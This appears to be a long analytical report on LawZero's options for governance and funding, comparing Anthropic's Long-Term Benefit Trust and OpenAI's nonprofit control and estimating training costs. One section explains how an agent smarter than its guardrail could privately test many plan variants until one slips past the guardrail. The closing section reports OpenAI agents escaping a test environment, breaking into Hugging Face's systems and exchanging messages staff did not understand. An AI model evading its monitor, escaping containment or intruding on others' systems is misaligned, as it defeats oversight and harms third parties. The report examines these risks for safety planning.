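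The Trust also advises the board and managers on the risks and social effects of AI. Its recent recruits are better known for public service than for technical work on AI. They include Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said he would contribute to its research on the economic effects of AI.

#### How the Trust has used its power

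The Trust's visible actions so far are board appointments. It chose Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, had become a director. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed, and Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust then held a four-to-three majority on the board.

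The Trust had lost that majority by 7 October 2026. Kreps was no longer on the board and one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong. The six remaining directors could therefore split three against three, in which case Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the deciding vote. The Trust can recover its majority by filling the seat, but it doesn't control the board until it does.

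The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with others who would. If the five trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could replace four directors, and those four could outvote the other three and appoint a new chief executive. This would be slow and very public. Nobody outside the company knows whether the possibility of being replaced has changed a decision, because the trustees could settle a dispute in private without any public record.

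#### Who can overrule the Trust

The lawyers who described the Trust's design in 2023 also disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The designers saw this as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Anthropic has not published the size of the majority needed. If a few large investors could reach it together, the Trust would survive only as long as they tolerated it. The post also notes that the company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, which would put the people the Trust is meant to restrain among those supervising it.

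Anthropic's public charter, its certificate of incorporation, does not contain the override. According to loops, the charter allows Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones only with the Trust's consent. Any power to dismantle the Trust must therefore be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders who read only the charter would think the Trust was safer than it is.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public will change the balance again. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, confirms that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. But a company owned by the seven co-founders will receive one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees will receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Public investors can therefore buy most of the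 company's economic value without being able to elect any director against the founders' wishes.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On his reading, final control has moved from investors to people who work at the company. These insiders may care more about the mission than an investment fund would, but most of them presumably also own shares. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

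The filing also provides for the loss of either special class of shares. When most of the founders have gone and their Class F share has disappeared, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so an outsider would need more than one election to take control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that if someone not bound by the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. The same article notes that the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on that committee.

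#### What LawZero could borrow from it

LawZero has no investors to restrain, but it could still let an outside body choose directors. On a board of seven, for example, a class of outside members could elect four directors, and the current leaders, as a second class, could fill the other three seats. If LawZero gradually moved towards building unsafe agents, the outside members could replace directors to stop it, a power that a guardian with only a veto would lack. If both classes also had to approve any change to the purposes, neither could rewrite the mission alone.

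Anthropic's experience suggests some rules for such a body. LawZero would have to publish the full agreement, including every way to override it. A deadline for filling vacancies, and a ban on letting a manager break ties while a seat was empty, would keep the outside majority from lapsing. The body would also need a waiting period before its members could work for LawZero or for an AI company. Anthropic's trustees aren't allowed to have a financial stake in the company, yet Cuéllar went straight from supervising it to working for it. Anyone who hopes for a senior job at a company has a financial reason to keep its managers happy, even without owning shares, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee.

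## What frontier-scale training costs and what LawZero can afford

LawZero's directors can control only a model that LawZero can afford to train. Its backers have given or promised about US$250 million, but Bengio expects a full-scale Scientist AI to cost billions. Whether LawZero needs a model of that size depends on how capable a guardrail has to be.

### Does a guardrail have to match the agent?

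At the launch, Bengio said that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World. He told 80,000 Hours that this is because every neural network makes some mistakes, and an agent much smarter than its guardrail can look for them, as people look for wording that gets past a chatbot's safety rules.

Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that proposes a single harmful plan will almost certainly fail. But if it can predict the guardrail's answers, it can privately check 10,000 variations and submit one only if it will pass. If the errors are independent, the agent has about a 63% chance of finding at least one variation that passes.

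Bengio has two answers to this problem. The first is that the Predictor would estimate how far it can trust each of its own probabilities, and the guardrail would reject actions when that trust is low. This helps, but a guardrail far weaker than the agent would be uncertain about many harmless plans and reject them too, so customers might switch it off. The second is that in the agentic version of Scientist AI, the same network would choose the actions and check them, so the agent could never be smarter than its guardrail. This does not help with Claude or Gemini, which are separate networks from the guardrail.

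A weaker guardrail could still be useful, because recognising a dangerous plan is often easier than inventing one. In 2023, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tested this by having GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws and using the weaker GPT-3.5 to look for them. GPT-3.5's checks, combined with a small amount of human review, substantially improved safety. But the two models were only about one generation apart, and the experiment covered short programs rather than long plans.

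The size of the tolerable gap greatly affects how much money LawZero needs. If a guardrail needed only a tenth of the agent's training compute, training it would cost about a tenth as much as training the agent.

### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In the first, it will train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones. In the second, it will continue training a much larger open model on the relabelled text with Scientist AI's objective. Bengio would prefer to start from a version of that model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

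Fine-tuning is cheap because the model has already learned most of what it needs. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of text. A model with 400 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

where 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Fine-tuning the same model on 50 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or 300 times fewer.

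Fine-tuning an existing model would save LawZero money, but the safety theorem's guarantee would no longer apply. The theorem assumes that training starts from random values, not from a model that has already learned to imitate people. Such a model may contain the human drives that Bengio wants to avoid, and fine-tuning might hide them instead of removing them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fine-tuned model would probably be fine anyway, but he was predicting what experiments would show and has no proof.

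The models LawZero can train from scratch keep the guarantee but are too weak to monitor the best agents. LawZero can get more capable models by fine-tuning, but these have no guarantee and can only be as good as the open models that other developers choose to publish. To get both the guarantee and the capability, someone has to pay for a very large training run from scratch.

### How much computing US$100 million buys

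AI researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations:

FLOP = processor-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the processor's peak speed that a real run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. At US$2.50 an hour, US$100 million rents 40 million processor-hours. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total is

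40,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

GPU rental prices rose sharply in 2026. On 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly on-demand price from US$3.85 to US$4.50 for an H100 and from US$7.15 to US$8.50 for the newer B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Rental prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to market data reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

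Other trackers show lower prices. Digital Citizen put the B200 at US$5.50 to US$5.80, only slightly above its January price of just under US$5. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a November median of US$5.45 for the newest group of processors, though a gaming card in that group pulls the median down. Contract length explains part of the difference. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced an index of one-year H100 contracts, which reportedly stood at about US$2.35 in March, far below Nebius's hourly rate.

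The table uses a low and a high price for each processor. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same precision as the H100 figure. The last two columns use estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used to train AI models. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its largest published estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

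| Processor and hourly price | FLOP for US$100 million | Cost of a run the size of GPT-4 | Cost of a run the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at US$2.50 | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | US$35 million | US$870 million |
| H100 at US$4.50 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | US$63 million | US$1.6 billion |
| B200 at US$5.50 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | US$34 million | US$850 million |
| B200 at US$8.50 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | US$52 million | US$1.3 billion |

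The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, but at these prices it provides only slightly more computation per dollar. If LawZero spent the whole C$300 million (about US$214 million) on a single successful run, it could reach 14% to 25% of Grok 4's training compute. The leading companies do not publish the training compute of their closed 2026 models, and no reliable public estimate exists.

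LawZero can easily afford its planned experiments. At US$5.50 an hour for a B200, training a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens costs about US$1 million. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example costs about US$200,000, compared with US$61 million for training the same model from scratch.

These figures assume that Scientist AI needs as much computing per token as an ordinary model. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, Bengio argues that his approach need not cost more. But proposing and assessing explanations for each record takes extra computing. If that tripled the computing per token, every run from scratch would cost three times as much.

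Owning processors can be much cheaper than renting them. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer cost £225 million, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025), and has 5,448 Nvidia processors, each about as fast as an H100. Spread over five years of constant use, the cost is roughly US$1.25 per processor-hour before electricity and staff. LawZero (2026) plans a dedicated computing facility in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. If it got a price close to Isambard's, it could do two to four times as much computing for the same money as by renting H100s. But owned processors lose value while they sit idle, and a small cluster takes a long time to finish a large run.

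### Staff, failed runs and users

A laboratory cannot spend its whole budget on one training run, because it must also pay its staff. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that Sam Ramadori expected LawZero to grow from about 40 people to 100 within a year and to well over 300 later. At the C$200,000 per employee assumed earlier, 100 people would cost C$20 million a year and 300 would cost C$60 million. If Canada and Germany spread their C$300 million over five years, a staff of 300 would use all of it, leaving nothing for compute. LawZero has said that the vast majority of its spending will go on compute, so it would need other funding to hire that many people.

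Researchers also need to run many small experiments before a large run, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about US$7 billion on computing in 2024, and that most of it went to research and experiments rather than the final training of released models. LawZero would have at least as much to test, because nobody has trained a large model with its objective.

Suppose LawZero spends C$100 million to employ 100 people for five years and the other C$200 million, about US$143 million, on computing. If experiments and failed runs take three-quarters of the computing budget, about US$36 million remains for a final run. At US$5.50 an hour for a B200, that buys 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. At US$8.50, it buys about two-thirds as much. LawZero could therefore train a large model from scratch, but it would be several years behind the frontier.

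Running a finished guardrail also costs money, since it has to check each action an agent takes. Reading text takes about two operations per weight for each token. If a guardrail with 400 billion weights reads 2,000 tokens per action, once for each of its two risk estimates, each check takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. At the same utilisation and the lower B200 price, that costs about half a US cent.

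Ten million checks a day would cost about US$20 million a year. A hundred million would cost almost US$200 million a year, nearly as much as Canada and Germany have promised in total. Software that processes the shared text only once could reduce these costs, but letting the Predictor reason before answering would increase them. Customers could pay for the service or run the guardrail on their own processors, which would require a copy of the weights.

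### How quickly these figures go out of date

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. It also estimates that researchers' improved methods reduce the compute language models need for the same result by a factor of roughly three each year, with a plausible range of about two to five.

The next table applies both trends to a run the size of Grok 4's, using the B200 at US$5.50 an hour throughout. The last column gives the cost of matching the original model's performance with the improved methods.

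| Years later | Largest run at that date (FLOP) | Cost of that run | Cost of matching the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | US$850 million | US$850 million |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | US$4.2 billion | US$280 million |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | US$21 billion | US$94 million |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | US$106 billion | US$31 million |

After two years, LawZero could plausibly afford to match the original model, but the largest run would by then use 25 times as much computing. More efficient algorithms would improve LawZero's models, but the companies would have them too, so LawZero would be no closer to the frontier. A guardrail two years behind could still monitor the many smaller and older agents that businesses use, though those agents are probably less dangerous than the newest ones.

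If growth had continued at this rate from July 2025, the largest run would have reached about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. At the prices in the first table, that run would cost between US$6 billion and US$12 billion, which fits Bengio's estimate of billions. It would be about 180 times as large as the final run in LawZero's example budget. This is an extrapolation, and growth may already have slowed. Very few organisations could pay US$106 billion for one run, so the trend probably can't continue for three years unless computing becomes much cheaper.

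The companies can pay for several attempts if a training run fails. Booth (2025), in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, noted that even ten times LawZero's launch money would be tiny compared with the roughly US$200 billion that technology giants spent on AI in 2024. In the autumn of 2026, Elon Musk said that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had secured US$40 billion in debt to buy processors and expand its data centres, as Asianet Newsable reported. That is nearly 190 times the Canadian and German commitment. These sums also cover buildings and serving customers, so they overstate the cost of competing on one model.

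### Public computing clusters

LawZero could ask governments for time on publicly owned computers, such as Britain's Isambard-AI. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports that the machine is more powerful than all of Britain's other supercomputers combined, with an "AI performance" of 21 exaflops (21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second). That figure is for low-precision arithmetic and includes the speedup from skipping zeros. At the precision used in this section and 40% utilisation, the machine performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

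If LawZero had Isambard-AI to itself, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 106 days, and one the size of Grok 4's would take more than seven years. In practice, LawZero would share such a machine with other scientists, who use Isambard-AI to study cancer scans, proteins and the social behaviour of dairy cattle.

Canada is planning its own public supercomputer. Torys (2026) reports that the federal government will provide up to C$890 million over seven years to design, build and operate it. This is about twice what Isambard-AI cost, but it also has to cover running costs. For-profit companies can take part only as partners in a consortium, which may favour a nonprofit such as LawZero. Even so, a tenth of the capacity of a machine the size of Isambard-AI would give LawZero only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, a third of what it took to train GPT-4.

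Public clusters are therefore better suited to LawZero's experiments than to a frontier run. Access to them may also be easier to obtain than cash. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a survey of government-backed AI projects worldwide, found that 59% of the projects are infrastructure and 32% are models. Infrastructure includes data centres and programmes that give researchers access to computing. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

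### A coalition of states

The coalition of countries that Bengio favours could pay for a frontier run. If ten governments, the number he gave as an example, shared the US$6 billion to US$12 billion estimated above, each would pay US$600 million to US$1.2 billion, roughly six to eleven times what Canada and Germany have each promised LawZero. Rich countries can afford that, but if the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, the next run would cost each of them at least US$3 billion, and they would have to agree to continue before they knew whether the first model worked.

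A coalition would also need one very large computer. Training across ten connected national clusters is much less efficient, because the processors constantly exchange results. The members would have to decide which country hosted the machine and what would happen if that country left. Governments paying this much would expect a say in how LawZero is run, and Bengio told Booth that he wanted to "bring governments into the governance of LawZero".

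### A company that adopts the method

A large AI company already has the processors, data and engineers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could reuse most of them, including the raw training text, the network designs and the training software.

Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might be the most willing to try an untested design because, unlike the leaders, it would have little to lose by moving staff to it. Bengio found this plausible, but neither could name a candidate. However, the companies furthest behind tend to have less money for a second large programme.

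Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that it might also form smaller partnerships with companies such as the Toronto developer Cohere to build its method into their models. Cohere was worth US$6.8 billion, compared with US$852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026. Cohere's entire value was therefore close to the low estimate for the cost of a single frontier run. A partnership with Cohere could give LawZero commercial experience and more computing, but not a guardrail trained at the scale of the largest agents.

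A company that trained the full model would also hold the weights and so control the guardrail, unless LawZero had negotiated other terms before handing over the method.

### Staying small and persuading others

Of these routes, LawZero has enough money to start only Bengio's current plan, which is to build a proof of concept and then ask for billions. LawZero intends to first release the software that labels its training data. This step should not need a large staff, because an engineer can classify a whole source, such as a database of proofs, without checking each statement in it. A small or fine-tuned guardrail could follow quickly, but Bengio expects the agentic version to take "more years than months".

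To persuade companies, LawZero needs evidence that its method makes a model more honest without making it less capable, and it has already had trouble measuring capability. Bengio said that most open models his team tested did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little fine-tuning of any kind. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely on the benchmarks. A lower score might therefore come from losing the effects of that training, not from the Scientist AI method. LawZero could separate the two effects by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same text with the ordinary objective, then comparing the copies on new questions.

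A model with 10 billion weights may seem honest only because it isn't capable of a complicated deception, so a good result from small models would leave doubt about larger ones. Results from a series of larger models would be more convincing, especially if the advantage in honesty held steady or grew as the models got larger. At the lower B200 price, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would cost about US$10 million, so LawZero could afford several. The series would also let LawZero measure how much weaker than an agent a guardrail can be before it misses dangerous plans.

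Timing is the biggest problem with this plan. Critics quoted in the 80,000 Hours summary fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. If LawZero needed two years to produce convincing results and frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, a company or government would have to pay for a frontier run 25 times as large as today's. Wiblin also doubted that companies working at a frantic pace would notice good results. Bengio agreed that they might not, and said public concern and stronger liability laws could give them a reason to look.

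## How OpenAI's nonprofit gave up and kept control

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began, like LawZero, as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders promised to develop AI for the public good. Within four years it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment. The nonprofit's board has chosen that company's directors ever since, although in 2024 OpenAI planned to end this arrangement.

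| Period | Who chose the directors of the AI business | What investors could earn |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | The nonprofit's board | Nothing, because there were no investors |
| 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board | Profits up to a cap |
| Plan of December 2024, later withdrawn | Probably the company's shareholders | Unlimited profits |
| Since October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, through special shares | Unlimited profits |

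### From a US$1 billion pledge to a capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 and announced that its backers had committed US$1 billion. Musk had urged his co-founders to name a figure well above US$100 million and had offered to cover whatever other donors did not give. OpenAI later said it had received about US$130 million in total donations, 13% of the announced sum. Musk gave US$38 million of this, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). A nonprofit has no right to money that donors have announced unless they have signed a legally enforceable agreement to give it.

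By 2017, the founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing. Evidence from Musk's later lawsuit showed that they considered many ways to raise the money, including a cryptocurrency. Musk left in 2018. OpenAI's lawyers said that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and quit when he failed to gain control of it.

OpenAI created its company in March 2019. Investors received no vote on its directors, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested US$1 billion that July, almost eight times what OpenAI received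 from all its donors.

The nonprofit kept control of the company but did much less itself, because the staff and research moved to the company. The nonprofit's annual expenses fell from US$51 million in 2018 to US$3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it received US$4,433 in contributions. By then, the company owned almost everything the nonprofit's directors were supposed to supervise, and it paid its employees partly in shares.

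### Why the board could not dismiss Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were legally entitled to do this without asking any investor, but he had his job back within five days.

The directors could not make the staff stay. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about US$86 billion. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so Microsoft could have continued much of the work without the nonprofit.

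The directors could still have refused to give in. Helen Toner, one of the four, reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. But the same researchers would then have built similar models at Microsoft, which had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The directors also explained little in public, so employees had no reason to think safety required Altman's removal.

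Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board, as did Altman and Brockman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. In March 2024, a law firm hired by the new board concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board.

The crisis is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if directors tried to stop a dangerous model. It more strongly suggests that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive gives directors little control when the staff, computing power and technology can all move with him to another company.

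### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors providing large sums needed "conventional equity". Some had already made part of their funding conditional on a new structure.

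The plan also had to satisfy two state attorneys general, because in the United States these officials protect property given to charity. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so both Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could have challenged the plan in court. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets.

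OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would keep control. The plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A copy of the same release, WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Ten days after dropping the plan, OpenAI still told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

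The nonprofit's directors had been willing to consider giving up control, so the nonprofit kept control mainly because outside officials had the legal authority to object. Public criticism probably helped, but critics could not have stopped the plan by themselves.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, worth US$130 billion at the time (CalMatters, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025), and a right to more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). Microsoft held roughly 27% and agreed to revised contract terms, described in Fortune (2025).

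The foundation controls the company through special Class N shares rather than its 26% stake. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the day before, sets out what those shares allow and when OpenAI must warn the state.

| Decision | Foundation's power | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | Sole power | 21 days before agreeing to remove this right |
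| Change the company's mission | Must approve | 21 days before agreeing |
| Sell the company or important assets | Must approve | 21 days before agreeing to a change of control |
| Create other shares that vote on directors | Must approve, with an exception for some Class B shares | 21 days if this materially reduces Class N rights |
| Release an AI model | Its safety committee can halt the release | Advance notice if the committee's powers change materially |

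The foundation must also approve changes to the company's governance guidelines, new Class N shares, and any charter or by-law amendment that would particularly harm its rights as the holder of Class N shares. Other shareholders therefore cannot simply vote its powers away. In this respect the foundation is better protected than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which a large enough majority of stockholders can override.

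The foundation can still give up its control, because under the memorandum its board alone decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares. The attorney general receives notice of a change of control but cannot veto it, so he would have to go to court to prevent one. The memorandum's wording on removing directors is also weaker than some summaries suggest. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes the foundation's authority to appoint and remove directors as exclusive, but the California memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointments.

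#### The safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend its board meetings, and the company must give him the information its directors get. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

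On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must disregard shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the balancing duty that directors of public benefit corporations normally have.

It may be hard to enforce, though. A director who believes that humanity is safer when OpenAI leads the field could honestly conclude that the mission requires a quick release. Because that decision would also please investors, a court would have to decide whether the director's reason was sincere. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) also points out that OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain is a coalition of critics that includes lawyers from the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for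 Safe Science and Technology.

#### Two boards with nearly the same members

In the autumn of 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 board members were also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. If all 11 vote and a simple majority decides, replacing a company director takes six votes, and at least four of them must come from the company's own directors.

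One advantage of the overlap is that the foundation's directors learn about the company's affairs firsthand. But the memorandum requires only two directors to serve solely on the foundation's board, and OpenAI appointed the second about six weeks before the deadline. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, so a company employee helps teach the directors how to supervise the company.

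Some directors also have financial ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a US$20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. These ties make it harder for the board to act as an outside check, though they do not prove that anyone has put private interests first.

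### What the foundation received for lifting the cap

The restructuring removed the limit on investors' profits. Suppose that over its lifetime the company pays out a total value V, and that the caps allowed investors and employees to receive at most K. Under a simplified version of the old structure, the nonprofit would have received

V − K if V is greater than K, and nothing otherwise.

With a fixed 26% stake, the nonprofit receives 0.26 × V. The two amounts are equal when V = K ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 × K. If the caps added up to US$1 trillion (an invented figure), its shares would compare as follows.

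| Total value paid out | Old structure | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| US$850 billion | Nothing | US$221 billion |
| US$1.35 trillion | US$350 billion | US$351 billion |
| US$5 trillion | US$4 trillion | US$1.3 trillion |

The foundation is better off under the new terms if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, and much worse off if it becomes the most valuable business in history. The cap was designed for the second case, to keep a few investors from owning most of the wealth that advanced AI might create. But the old claim would have paid nothing until investors had received their full return, while the foundation can sell shares and spend the money now.

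The foundation began 2025 with about US$14 million and ended the year with US$167 billion on paper, which made it the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The year-end total includes US$26.8 billion for its right to further shares.

The OpenAI Foundation has spent very little of its wealth so far. It gave away about US$41 million in 2025 and promised in March 2026 to grant at least US$1 billion over the next year, which is about 0.6% of its assets. Private foundations must normally pay out 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be about US$8.4 billion. That would fund a frontier-scale Scientist AI every year at the lower end of the cost range estimated earlier. However, the rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because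 it is not legally a private foundation, and selling so many shares quickly could be difficult.

### How fundraising and a share listing change its position

New investors reduce the foundation's share of the profits without reducing its votes. In March 2026, OpenAI raised US$122 billion at a valuation of US$852 billion, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. The new investors therefore bought about 14.3% of the company. If the foundation bought nothing and its stake shrank in proportion, it would have fallen to

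26% × (1 − 122 ÷ 852) ≈ 22%.

That smaller share would be worth about US$190 billion, which fits Not For Private Gain's estimate of close to US$200 billion. The foundation would keep all its Class N rights even if its stake fell to 5%, though it would then have much less money to gain or lose from the company's decisions.

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to the US securities regulator in June 2026 but said it had not decided on a date, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" because of AI safety concerns, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

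A stock market listing would not by itself give public investors the power to elect directors. The foundation would have to agree to any important reduction in its Class N rights, and California would receive 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would also survive a listing, because the contract is not public.

A listing could still make the foundation's powers harder to use. If the safety committee halted an important model, the share price might fall within minutes, and employees planning to sell shares would lose money. A pending share sale gave employees a reason to oppose the board in November 2023, and in a listed company many of them could have such a reason on any trading day.

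### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" by moving its work into a for-profit business. He asked the court to remove both men from their posts, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI return money to the nonprofit, reportedly US$130 billion to US$150 billion. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them.

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts came with no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, that a nonprofit board still ran it, and that Musk sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company and that it had created value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

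On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. California law allowed three years for his claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and two for his claim that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. The jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims.

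Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk learned about the conduct is a question of fact.

Musk is right that the court did not decide whether OpenAI broke its promises, so the verdict does not establish that a charity may move its work into a company in this way. It does show that a time limit on lawsuits works poorly when the change is gradual. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had to explain what was wrong with a small, capped-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, and by the time the consequences were obvious, it was too late to sue.

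### The safety crisis of 2026 as a test

The new structure faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own agents were responsible. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had noticed agents exchanging messages in May but did not understand the significance of the messages. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

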